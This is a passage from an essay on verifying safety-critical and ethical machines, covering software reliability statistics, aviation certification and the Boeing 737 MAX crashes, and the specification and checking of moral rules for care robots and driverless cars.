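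They then considered ways around the problem, such as extrapolating from debugging. In an earlier NASA experiment, testers removed bugs from a program one at a time, and after six bugs its failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once the testers had removed 23 bugs. But the last bug would cause failures so rarely that it alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

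Another way is to test faster than real time, but how long this takes depends on how often the system has to act. A flight control system takes in at least ten inputs a second, so it has at least 36,000 chances to fail in every hour of flight. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years for a system that acts once a day and to 16 days for one that acts once a month. A care robot that faces one serious moral choice a day is more like these slow systems than like an autopilot. However, the calculation assumes that the tester can tell immediately whether each answer is right.

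The third way is redundancy. Three programs ought to be safer than one, just as two valves are. Separate teams write three versions from the same specification, and the aircraft follows any output that at least two of them agree on. Suppose that each version fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, without any version needing an extraordinary amount of testing.

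The benefit of using several versions depends on their failing independently. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as about once in 100 hours. To find out, a tester would have to watch for joint failures, which must be extremely rare if the system is to meet its target. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million. A tester who ran that system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure, and might then assume independence and conclude that the system was several hundred times more reliable than it was.

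Experiments give good reason to doubt that separately written programs fail independently. In the best known, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. Far more versions failed together than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately will tend to get the same ones wrong. And if the shared specification contains a mistake, every version will reproduce it. One analysis of the Knight and Leveson data found that voting among three versions still improved reliability by a factor of five to nine, but that isn't enough to reach a failure rate of one in a billion.

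#### Littlewood and Strigini

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that evidence can change. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without a failure should give it even odds of running another t hours without one. The probability that it will run another s hours without a failure is t/(t + s), so after 1,000 hours without a failure, she should give it only about one chance in 1,000 of running another million hours without one.

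She can be more confident if she had good reason to trust the program before the test. But Littlewood and Strigini show that nearly all of her confidence would have to come from that earlier trust. To believe after 1,000 hours of testing that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, she must essentially have believed it before the test.

A good development process is the natural source of confidence in a new system, but the confidence it can provide is limited. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts would be a respectable record for a software company, but the probability would be only 11/12, leaving a one in 12 chance that the new system misses its target. The calculation also assumes that the new project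 resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure that similarity. Proof is limited too, because it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier argument and thought that its basic message still held. Cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulations were faithful and whether the test oracle could recognise a wrong answer. They also objected to readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

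#### When engineers can put a number on software

Rob Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, replied in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that measuring software reliability is sometimes possible and worthwhile. His team built an automatic tester that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and at that rate a modest 32-core machine could try them all within a day. For larger programs that answer separate requests, about 4.6 million tests without a failure support a claim, with 99% confidence, of at most one failure in a million requests.

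Ashmore also shows what can go wrong when engineers don't measure a program's failure rate. Suppose a program and a mechanical part back each other up, so that both must fail to cause an accident, while a third part can cause the accident by itself. The mechanical part fails at a rate of 10⁻² and the third part at 10⁻⁵. If engineers treat the program as practically perfect, the third part looks like the main danger and they work on that. But if they can justify a failure rate no lower than 10⁻² for the program, the joint failure has a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of the third part, and they have been working on the smaller danger.

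But he concedes that for software that runs continuously, as aircraft software does, his 4.6 million tests become 4.6 million hours of testing, which he describes as "stretching the bounds of plausibility". Even that much testing would only support a claim of one failure in a million hours, a rate a thousand times higher than the aviation target.

Daniels and Tudor go further and reject the statistics for most software, because the chance of failure is seldom constant. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for about 35,000 hours without a failure, then failed on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini would answer that the uncertainty remains and that probability is the natural way to express it. Both sides agree that a test of practical length cannot show that complex flight software meets the target.

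### What the certificate rests on

*Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the A320, even though it had certified the airliner. Littlewood and Strigini complained that regulators demand a very low failure probability but accept an inadequate substitute for proof, since nobody can prove that the demand has been met.

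The substitute has four parts. Developers follow a strict process and leave records that others can check. Engineers analyse how the system could fail and what would happen next. They design conservatively, separating critical functions and making sure no single failure is catastrophic. And they reuse designs that have flown for years. None of these gives a failure rate for the software, but together they can give good reasons for confidence.

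The strongest evidence that software standards such as DO-178B work is their safety record. According to Daniels and Tudor, in nearly 30 years no airliner carrying passengers was destroyed because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote. Both work for firms in the industry, one of which sells verification tools, but a crash with that cause would be hard to hide. This record is better evidence that the process is adequate than any calculation could be. However, regulators did not have it when they approved the first of these systems, and it covers only software whose designers worked in much the same way.

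Overall accident rates are very low. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in about 5.8 million. The rate for accidents of every kind was 1.13 per million flights. Fatal accidents are so few that their yearly figures vary widely. The association counted only one in 2023. In 2025, a collision over Washington killed 67 people and an Air India crash in Ahmedabad killed 260. If an average flight lasts about two hours, the 2024 figure is equivalent to one fatal accident from any cause in about 12 million hours, compared with the one severe accident in a million hours from which the British authority had started.

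People disagree about where this safety comes from. In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, Winfield and Jirotka (2018) argue that people trust airliners because they know the industry is highly regulated and has an outstanding safety record. They attribute that record to good design, tough certification and public investigation of accidents, as most regulators would. They suggest that some robots, such as driverless cars, should have a similar regulator and accident investigation branch.

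The sociologist John Downer is much more sceptical about certification. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that no test or calculation can establish in advance that a complex machine is as reliable as an airliner has to be. Every test simplifies the world, and somebody has to judge whether the simplification matters. In bird-strike tests, for example, engineers fire dead birds into a running engine, and experts have argued over the number, weight and speed of the birds. Regulators can't redo all these judgements, so in Downer's account they largely decide which engineers to trust and then present the result as a finding about the aircraft.

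Downer instead thinks airliners became safe because manufacturers changed their designs slowly, so that the lessons of one generation still applied to the next, and had decades of flights and accidents to learn from. Some of those accidents revealed things that nobody could reasonably have known. In 1988, a large part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Downer argues that the engineers' beliefs about how metal fatigue would spread were false but well founded by the standards of the time.

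Like Downer, Winfield and Jirotka count investigation among the reasons for trust, but the two accounts differ over what a new industry would gain by copying aviation. If certification is a large part of why we can trust aircraft, a robot regulator could deliver some of the benefit fairly soon. If Downer is right, the regulator would produce similar paperwork without the decades of experience that made aviation's paperwork credible. The arithmetic supports Downer in that nobody could have measured the reliability of flight software before it flew, but it doesn't show that certification contributes little. Aviation has had both strict certification and extensive experience for so long that we can't use its record to separate their effects.

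### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. The model had been in service for less than two years and had passed every stage of certification.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. It activated without any command from the pilots, based on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

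The software met its requirements, as Daniels and Tudor point out. The mistake came earlier, in the hazard assessment. Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise it and respond correctly within about four seconds. The ban on single failures applies to catastrophic conditions, so a system in the major class could depend on one sensor.

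The assumption was poor. When Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, it did not reproduce the false sensor reading, which set off a confusing series of other warnings on the real flights. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session, and had found the result catastrophic. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing left MCAS out of airline pilots' manuals, so they could hardly be expected to diagnose the fault quickly.

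The FAA might have caught this, but it had delegated much of the work. For decades it has authorised manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it lacks the staff and often the expertise to do everything itself. By late 2016 it had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, and it eventually let the company approve MCAS as well. Several FAA engineers did not know how powerful the system had become. If Downer is right that regulators mainly judge people, the FAA failed at its central task, because it trusted Boeing's judgement when Boeing was under commercial pressure to finish quickly and to spare airlines the cost of retraining their pilots.

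Learning from experience, the other source of safety, was too slow to prevent a second crash. After the first, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The FAA itself estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, the FAA among the last, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

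Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never to overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. The FAA required simulator training for pilots. In December 2020, Congress gave the agency more control over the company employees who act on its behalf, and required it to check assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating assessment of a novel critical system. The FAA's 2024 guidance implements another part of that law, under which manufacturers should clearly document failures and pilots' response times. Manufacturers should now also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. In the guidance, the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake.

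These reforms concern the design, but certification also depends on the factory building what the regulator approved. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died. The panel came off because workers had not refitted the four bolts that held it in place.

After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, nobody defended the requirements for MCAS, the flight-control software involved, because everyone agrees that an airliner should not crash. People have no such agreement about when a care robot should call a nurse.

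## Deciding which moral choices the machine will make and what counts as right

A hospital can make a care robot easier to assess by letting it make fewer moral choices. For each choice the hospital leaves to the robot, somebody has to state what counts as right and then check whether the robot does it. Some critics think the robot should not make any moral choices.

### Whether the machine needs to make moral choices

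Most machines that can hurt people do no moral reasoning. A lift door has a sensor that stops it closing on passengers, a lawnmower has a guard over its blades, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) that robots need safety features and restricted settings like these, not moral reasoning.

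They distinguish between working in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Corti, for example, is a program that analyzes emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on its estimates, but a human operator decides what to do, so Corti does not need ethics.

Some machine ethicists reply that robots are becoming too complex for their designers to predict, so the robots need moral competence to govern themselves. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that an unpredictable machine is harmless in the right setting. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, could not predict its next move, but this endangered nobody because the program could only play Go.

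Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also accuse machine ethicists of inconsistency for saying both that robots need morality because they are unpredictable and that morality will lead the public to trust them. They grant that we sometimes trust unpredictable people, but think nobody can expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trusted. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

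#### The replies

Eight researchers replied to a critique of artificial moral agents in a joint paper, mostly giving their individual views (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, 2019). One of them, Fabio Fossa, imagines a very weak but clear-headed patient who decides to stop eating. A robot that keeps feeding her without physically hurting her is safe but may still be wronging her.

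Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan (not the Ryan who wrote *In AI We Trust*) generalise the point. Safety is not enough in three kinds of case, according to Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*:

- The machine could prevent harm by acting, as when someone falls into a river.
- It has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a triage robot would.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine.

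They would give a machine the decision only where leaving it to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

Formosa and Ryan also doubt that restricting the setting will always work. Robbins has since proposed "envelopment", which means enclosing an AI system in surroundings that its designers fully understand, as a dishwasher encloses the dishes. For driverless cars, this would mean special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everyone outside the zones would remain exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous than driverless cars. Inside the zones, a car could still break down in front of another, or an animal could get in.

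These examples show that a safe machine can still act wrongly, but not that it has to reason about ethics. A designer could decide in advance that the robot must stop feeding a competent patient who refuses food, and the robot would only have to follow the instruction. Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, thinks this works wherever the machine deals with a limited range of facts. The programmers apply the moral principles and give the machine instructions of the form "if the facts are p, do x". He would handle even a driverless car's dilemmas this way, taking the answers from the law. In his view, machines will need to reason morally themselves once they can learn about any subject and act freely in the world. Since he wrote, large language models have brought such machines much closer.

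The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks. Rosas replies that a machine is dangerously unpredictable when it understands the world but has no moral rules, so giving it moral rules is a reason to trust it more. We can also predict that a machine will follow its rules without predicting exactly what it will do. AlphaGo's next move could surprise people, but nobody doubted that it would be legal. Likewise, a nurse could rely on a robot never to force medicine on a competent patient, even without knowing which of several permitted actions it would take instead.

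But the charge has force where people want a moral machine because they cannot foresee the situations it will meet, since they will have little evidence of how it behaves in those situations. Formosa and Ryan partly concede this, accepting that a simple bomb is easier to predict than a weapon that may hold its fire when it detects a child.

Adam Poulsen, the joint paper's lead author, offers a compromise that would help an assessor. He would let machines make moral decisions only in situations fixed in advance, and would always put safety first. His example is a wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering but locks the controls when she is about to hit something. Susan and Michael Anderson, who also contributed, would keep people in charge where the ethics is disputed. Alan Winfield doubts that anyone should use explicit ethical agents outside the laboratory, and would require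 public consultation and tougher certification first.

Under Poulsen's approach, a hospital might let its robot decide when to repeat a reminder and whether to call a nurse, but never whether to restrain a patient. Even with so few choices, someone still has to define when calling a nurse is right.

### Moral disagreement and the missing oracle

A tester can check a calculator's division by multiplying back, but she has no such test oracle for a robot's decision to call a nurse. Two testers may read the same record and agree that the patient was competent, refused twice and came to no harm, yet one passes the robot and the other fails it. Running the test again won't settle this, because they disagree about what the robot should be required to do.

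Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists who have spent years trying to verify ethical machines, see this as a basic obstacle. They ask how we can state general properties for a machine to satisfy if we can't define the correct output for a particular input (Dennis and Fisher, *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, 2024). In an earlier paper, they suggested that without an agreed moral framework, the best we can hope for is a machine that chooses the right outcome most of the time (Dennis and Fisher, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, 2018). But even measuring how often it does so requires an oracle, a way to determine the right outcome in each case.

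Disagreement doesn't affect every case. A robot that leaves a patient lying on the floor while it finishes delivering lunch has failed on any sensible view. The assessor therefore has a partial oracle, and how far it reaches depends on how people write the requirement down. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, suggest three forms: formal rules, example scenarios, and a statistical envelope, meaning limits on the machine's results over a large set of test cases. For a care robot they might look like this:

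| Form | Possible requirement | What people must agree on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rules | Never give a drug that a competent patient has refused | A principle and the meaning of its terms | Rules can conflict or have unforeseen results |
| Example scenarios | In these 200 cases, do what the panel chose | The right answer in each case | Other cases remain open |
| Statistical envelope | Over 10,000 varied cases, override a competent patient in fewer than 1 in 1,000 | How to classify each result, and a tolerable rate | Some wrongs are allowed, and the rate depends on the mix of cases |

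Engineers can sometimes prove that a machine obeys formal rules in every case. But as Charisi and colleagues point out, whoever chooses the principles settles old philosophical disputes in an ad hoc way.

Ethicists can agree on the right choice in a particular case without agreeing on a moral theory. One may want a robot to respect a patient's refusal because patients have rights, and another because patients who are overruled stop cooperating. The Andersons' program GenEth turns such verdicts into a general principle. It scores each option on features such as harm and respect for autonomy, takes the difference between the two options' scores on each feature, and learns inequalities that reproduce the ethicists' choices. Suppose that reminding a patient again is 2 points better than leaving her alone at preventing harm, but 1 point worse for her autonomy. The principle might be to remind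 her whenever the gain is at least 2 and the loss is no more than 1.

People can read and criticise a principle like that. But between the cases the ethicists judged, the program has drawn a moral boundary that none of them chose. The list of features isn't neutral either. Charisi and colleagues note that deciding to consider an action's consequences but not its motive already goes some way towards choosing a moral theory.

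A statistical envelope suits learned systems, because their developers can seldom guarantee the result in any one case. But someone has to judge the 10,000 results, so testers still need an oracle, and on a larger scale. A robot that overrides one competent patient in 2,000 would also meet the requirement in the table, though that patient could still say it had wronged her.

A hospital can use more than one form. Charisi and colleagues suggest, for example, that a machine could follow a fixed policy when someone might die, but learn its owner's preferences in matters of autonomy.

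### Germany's rules for driverless cars

In 2016 Germany's transport minister asked a commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired it. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the country's automobile club and consumer federation. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules, and the German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement its results, according to Traffic Technology Today.

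The commission wanted manufacturers above all to prevent dilemmas, for example by making cars brake well and drive defensively. Three of its rules concern accidents that a car can no longer avoid:

- **Rule 7:** Human life comes first. The car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- **Rule 8:** A genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, depends on the particular situation. Nobody can standardise such decisions or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.
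- **Rule 9:** The car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and nobody may offset victims against one another. Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

Rule 7 is clear enough to test, but the commission gave counterexamples to it. Damage to property could include an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, either of which might hurt many people. The commission kept the rule because it was technically feasible and offered the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases. That choice is reasonable, but it means a car could pass every test of Rule 7 and still do the wrong thing.

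The ban on using personal features in Rule 9 is unusual because a tester can check it without knowing the right manoeuvre. She can run the same emergency twice, changing only a pedestrian's age. If the car behaves differently, it has broken the rule.

The commission was less sure whether the number of people harmed should count. It refused to allow the sacrifice of one person to save several others. Yet it thought that manufacturers might be allowed to program cars in advance to minimise casualties, if this reduced every road user's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

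Suppose that a car must hit either a group of five people or one person standing alone, and that each of the six was equally likely to be the one alone. Each person's chance of being hit is one in six if cars always spare the larger group, and five in six if they always spare the smaller. Before they knew where they would be standing, all six therefore had reason to prefer sparing the larger group. On real roads, however, the risks are rarely equal. Someone who usually walks alone will be hit more often than others under this policy, so it could make her worse off.

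The members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it cannot save them all. They recommended further study.

Rule 8 gives an assessor nothing to test. The commission reasoned that a court can look back at the circumstances and find that a driver who killed one person to save others acted unlawfully but was not necessarily culpable, and that nobody can program such judgements in advance. The commission may be right, but a car in such a situation will still do something, and even braking in a straight line may kill one person and spare another. Formosa and Ryan make a similar point about disagreement in general: people often have to choose before they have settled an argument, and some machines will have to as well.

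### Rules for a care robot

The German commission mentioned care robots in passing. It had no objection to robots that lay out a patient's medicine, but thought that forcing her to take it would be incompatible with her autonomy. Engineers need more precise guidance. The SLEEC method, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, is a way to turn such principles into rules that a machine can follow.

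Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe the method in five stages:

1. Developers list what the machine can sense and do.
2. Users, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others agree on rules.
3. Software checks the rules for conflicts and gaps.
4. Engineers build the rules into the machine's training and controls.
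5. They verify that the machine obeys them.

If a stage fails, the developers can go back to an earlier one, and if that doesn't help, they abandon the project.

The participants make most of the moral choices in the second stage, when they choose a principle, find a practical stand-in for it, and connect the stand-in to something the machine can do. For autonomy, the stand-in might be the user's assent, which a robot can check with voice recognition. They then write a rule that names an event, a response, usually a time limit, and any exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that such a rule governs how a machine responds to particular conditions, not its overall goals. A set of good rules therefore doesn't make the whole machine ethical. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) similarly calls a full ethical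 review of the system essential.

Calinescu and colleagues apply the method to ALMI, a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules concern emergencies:

- **Smoke:** When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- **Fall:** When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not assent. In that case, do not call for four minutes.

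Software found that these two rules can conflict, though both look sensible. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute, while the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict because the robot then always has at least a minute left to call.

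However, this repair has a moral drawback, because the rule now forbids the call for only one minute after the user refuses it, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke would have protected her refusal better. The software can detect that two rules are incompatible, but people have to decide which should take priority.

Another check found a more serious fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the fall rule would stop the robot from calling for help when she needed it most. The repaired rule bans the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent. To follow it, the robot must now be able to ask whether she is all right and recognise whether she answers. Software found this fault by comparing the rules with the robot's safety purpose, which it could not have done if nobody had written that purpose down.

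Responsiveness is also a matter of degree. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) write SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic in the hope of helping machines resolve ethical dilemmas. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, so a drowsy user could count as partly responsive. But somebody would still have to decide how responsive she must be for her refusal to count.

Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the robot if the participants could not agree on the rules, and they regard that as a good outcome. Cancelling is certainly better than hiding the disagreement in the software, but it harms people who need care if, as the Andersons argue, there are too few human carers. Requiring everyone to agree also lets anyone who prefers to have no robot block it.

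### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher concluded from a mistake in their own work that a moral requirement can be wrong even when the right people have approved a set of readable rules. They had helped to build Juno, a system that can apply various ethical theories, and used it to control a simulated smart home. The home was supposed to get people out if there was a fire at night, but it didn't.

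The home followed the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. The usual example is a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for her pain, knowing that it may shorten her life. The doctrine can permit this because the doctor does not intend the patient's death, and the morphine, not her death, relieves the pain. It would not permit the doctor to end her pain by killing her.

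To make the doctrine usable by a machine, the designers gave every action and consequence a number called its utility, which is positive if it is good and negative if it is bad. An action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is not bad.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
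5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones overall.

The home could turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The designers gave "lights on" a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, "people are safe" a utility of +10, and everything else a utility of zero. They also specified that people can see if it is daytime or the lights are on, that people leave if they can see and the home attempts an evacuation, and that they are safe if they leave.

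At night, the four options come out as follows:

| Option | Lights on | People safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn on the lights only | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do both | −1 | +10 | +9 |

Attempting an evacuation in the dark achieves nothing, because people can't see their way out. Doing both is the only option with a positive total, so no other option meets the fifth condition.

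But it violates the fourth condition. The system checks whether one thing is a means to another by testing whether the second would still have happened without the first. With the lights off, people could not have seen to leave and would not have been safe. "Lights on" is therefore a means to safety, and because its utility is −1, it counts as a bad means to a good end. The system treats using a little electricity to save lives like killing a patient to end her pain. No option meets all five conditions, so the home does not evacuate people.

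Dennis and Fisher attribute the plan's failure to the fourth condition, but in the simplified version they print, the plan also fails the second and third. It fails the second because "lights on" is bad and is an intended consequence of turning on the lights. It fails the third because no intended consequence is good: they list leaving the house as an intended consequence of the evacuation, but not being safe. Such mistakes are easy to make even in a model this small.

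When Juno's designers first published it, they could not agree on how to fix the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of having the lights on, with a utility of 0 for "lights on" and −1 for "electricity used". People would be just as safe if the lights used no electricity, so the bad consequence would no longer be a means to the good one. If the designers also listed safety as an intended consequence, doing both would meet all five conditions, with the same total of +9.

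In the repaired version, the designers have changed only how they describe the facts. The fire, the house and everyone's values are the same, but the verdict has gone from forbidden to permitted. This is worrying because a person who approves the rules is unlikely to notice how the rules divide up the facts.

She could have read every line of the original model and agreed with it. Electricity costs something, safety matters far more, people need light to find their way out, and many thoughtful people accept the doctrine of double effect. The problem comes from combining these assumptions. A demonstration might not have revealed it either. People can see without the lights by day, so with safety listed as an intended consequence, the same home would evacuate successfully.

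Approval is still useful, because stakeholders can tell us what they value and are good at recognising a terrible result. It would be better to show them what the rules imply in particular cases, such as a fire at night, as well as asking them to read the rules. Dennis and Fisher suggest also stating a general requirement, for example that the home must always attempt an evacuation if there is a fire. Model checking, an automatic method, can then look for cases where the rules would break this requirement. The requirement can serve as a standard for checking the rules because hardly anyone disagrees with it.

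### How to answer moral disagreement

#### Scepticism

The most radical answer is that there is no standard of correctness. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise this possibility against the claim that machines could be better moral reasoners than people. They mention error theory, which holds that there are no moral truths, and moral scepticism, which holds that there are some but we cannot know them. If either is right, nobody could show that a machine's moral judgement was better than ours.

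Formosa and Ryan reply with the example of a car that must either hit a tree and kill its passenger or drive on and kill a child. A human driver would react by instinct, whereas a machine might have time to take moral considerations into account. They think the machine's way of deciding is better, whether or not there are objective moral truths. But the example shows at most that the machine's procedure is better, because a machine can consider everything relevant and still give it the wrong weight.

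A more practical reply is that scepticism would also undermine moral judgements that people already make. Hospitals judge whether nurses treat patients properly without first refuting error theory. The call for a moratorium on moral machines would be undermined too, since it is itself a moral recommendation. A hospital needs a standard that its patients and staff have good reason to accept, much as computer makers agreed on a way to round a third without discovering a uniquely correct one. The comparison is limited, though, because hardly anyone minds how a computer rounds the last digit, while a patient may have excellent reasons to reject a convention about when a robot can override her.

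#### Clear cases

We can disagree about trolley problems and still agree on many other moral questions. Formosa and Ryan point out that every plausible moral theory condemns killing people for fun, and that people broadly agree on the laws of war and the main principles of medical ethics. The Andersons build their machines' principles from cases on which ethicists agree.

Agreement among experts is probably the best source of test cases, but it can miss things that machines need to know and people find too obvious to mention. Charisi and colleagues cite a puzzle called "Cake or Death", about an agent that doesn't know whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. No human needs help with that, but it is hard to say which of our countless obvious judgements a given machine must have. Agreement can also depend on which experts are asked. Charisi and colleagues warn that a machine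 designed in one society may carry that society's values into another that doesn't share them.

The greatest difficulty is that we may not learn much from clear cases about how a machine will act in unclear ones. A robot that never leaves a patient on the floor has passed an important test, but this is weak evidence of what it will do when a frightened, slightly confused patient refuses her medicine. Keeping a person in charge of the disputed cases would help if the robot could recognise them and the person didn't simply accept its recommendations.

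#### Moral uncertainty

Another approach builds moral disagreement into the machine's decisions. The machine assigns each moral view a probability, estimates how wrong each action would be under each view, and chooses the action with the lowest expected wrongness.

Suppose a patient refuses an important drug, and the robot assigns an 80% probability to the view that it should leave her alone and 20% to the view that it should call a nurse. Wrongly calling the nurse is a small intrusion, with a harm score of 1. Wrongly failing to call could seriously hurt the patient, so it has a harm score of 10. The expected harm is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for calling and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for not calling. The robot should therefore call, even though it assigns an 80% probability to the view that calling is wrong.

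This captures something sensible, since we often take precautions against unlikely but serious mistakes. But it is unclear where the numbers should come from. If the harm of failing to call were rated below 4 instead of at 10, the robot should leave her alone. Someone who thinks the patient has a right to refuse may also deny that violating that right can be measured on the same scale as damage to her health. And an agent that thought cake and death equally likely to be right, with equal stakes, would have no reason to prefer cake. So the method works only if people have already ruled out the absurd views and agreed on rough stakes for the rest. An assessor could then check the robot's arithmetic, but she would have no better oracle for the numbers than for the original decision.

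#### Fair procedure

People who disagree about what counts as right may still agree on how to decide. Charisi and colleagues conclude that society will eventually have to choose the criteria for an ethical machine. In practice, they expect several layers of decisions. Regulators would set general standards, designers might add stricter ones, and users could express their own preferences within those limits. For instance, a patient might tell her care robot how much privacy she wants. But many users will never change the default settings, so whoever chooses the defaults will decide for them.

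If a fair procedure decides what the machine should do, an assessor can check whether the machine does it. We handle much of our disagreement over law and medicine this way. This approach is probably the most promising for hospitals, whose ethics committees already have to reach decisions while their members disagree.

A fair procedure can still produce a bad rule. The German commission consulted widely and published its reasons, but it included two car company executives and no one whose job was to speak for pedestrians. Its members also failed to agree on some of the hardest cases. A patient who thinks the robot wronged her may not be satisfied to hear that a committee approved its rules. But unlike the sub-postmasters who disputed Horizon's figures, she can find out which rule was followed and who adopted it, and can argue for changing it, if the hospital publishes the rules and records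 how the robot applied them.

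## Proving that a rule-based machine keeps to its moral rules

Once a hospital has chosen rules for its care robot, someone has to check whether the robot obeys them. Tests cover only the situations that testers try. But if the robot decides by consulting written rules, engineers can sometimes prove that it will obey them in every situation within stated limits. Researchers have done this for a prototype aircraft controller and a few small robots, but it is still unusual. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation…*, note that most attempts to build ethical machines are evaluated only informally or not at all.

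### How model checking works

Most of these proofs use model checking. For example, model checking could show whether the hospital pill dispenser always alerts a nurse when a patient refuses a dose for the second time.

1. Engineers build a model, which is a set of states and the possible steps between them. A state might record what the dispenser is doing, how often the patient has refused this dose, and how many refusals the dispenser has stored. The steps include events outside its control, such as a refusal or a change of battery.
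2. They write the requirement as a property in temporal logic, which can express what happens over time. Here it might be □(second refusal → ○ alert nurse), where □ means "always" and ○ means "at the next step".
3. A program called a model checker follows every possible step from the first state, then every step from each new state. It turns back whenever it reaches a state it has already examined, so the search ends even though the dispenser could run for ever.
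4. If the property fails, the checker prints a counterexample, which is a run that breaks it.

In this case, the patient might refuse the dose, and someone might then change the battery during the ten-minute wait, wiping the stored count of refusals. When the patient refuses again, the dispenser starts another wait instead of alerting the nurse. Few testers would think of changing the battery at that moment. If the designers move the count to permanent memory and a new search finds no violation, they have proved that the property holds for the model.

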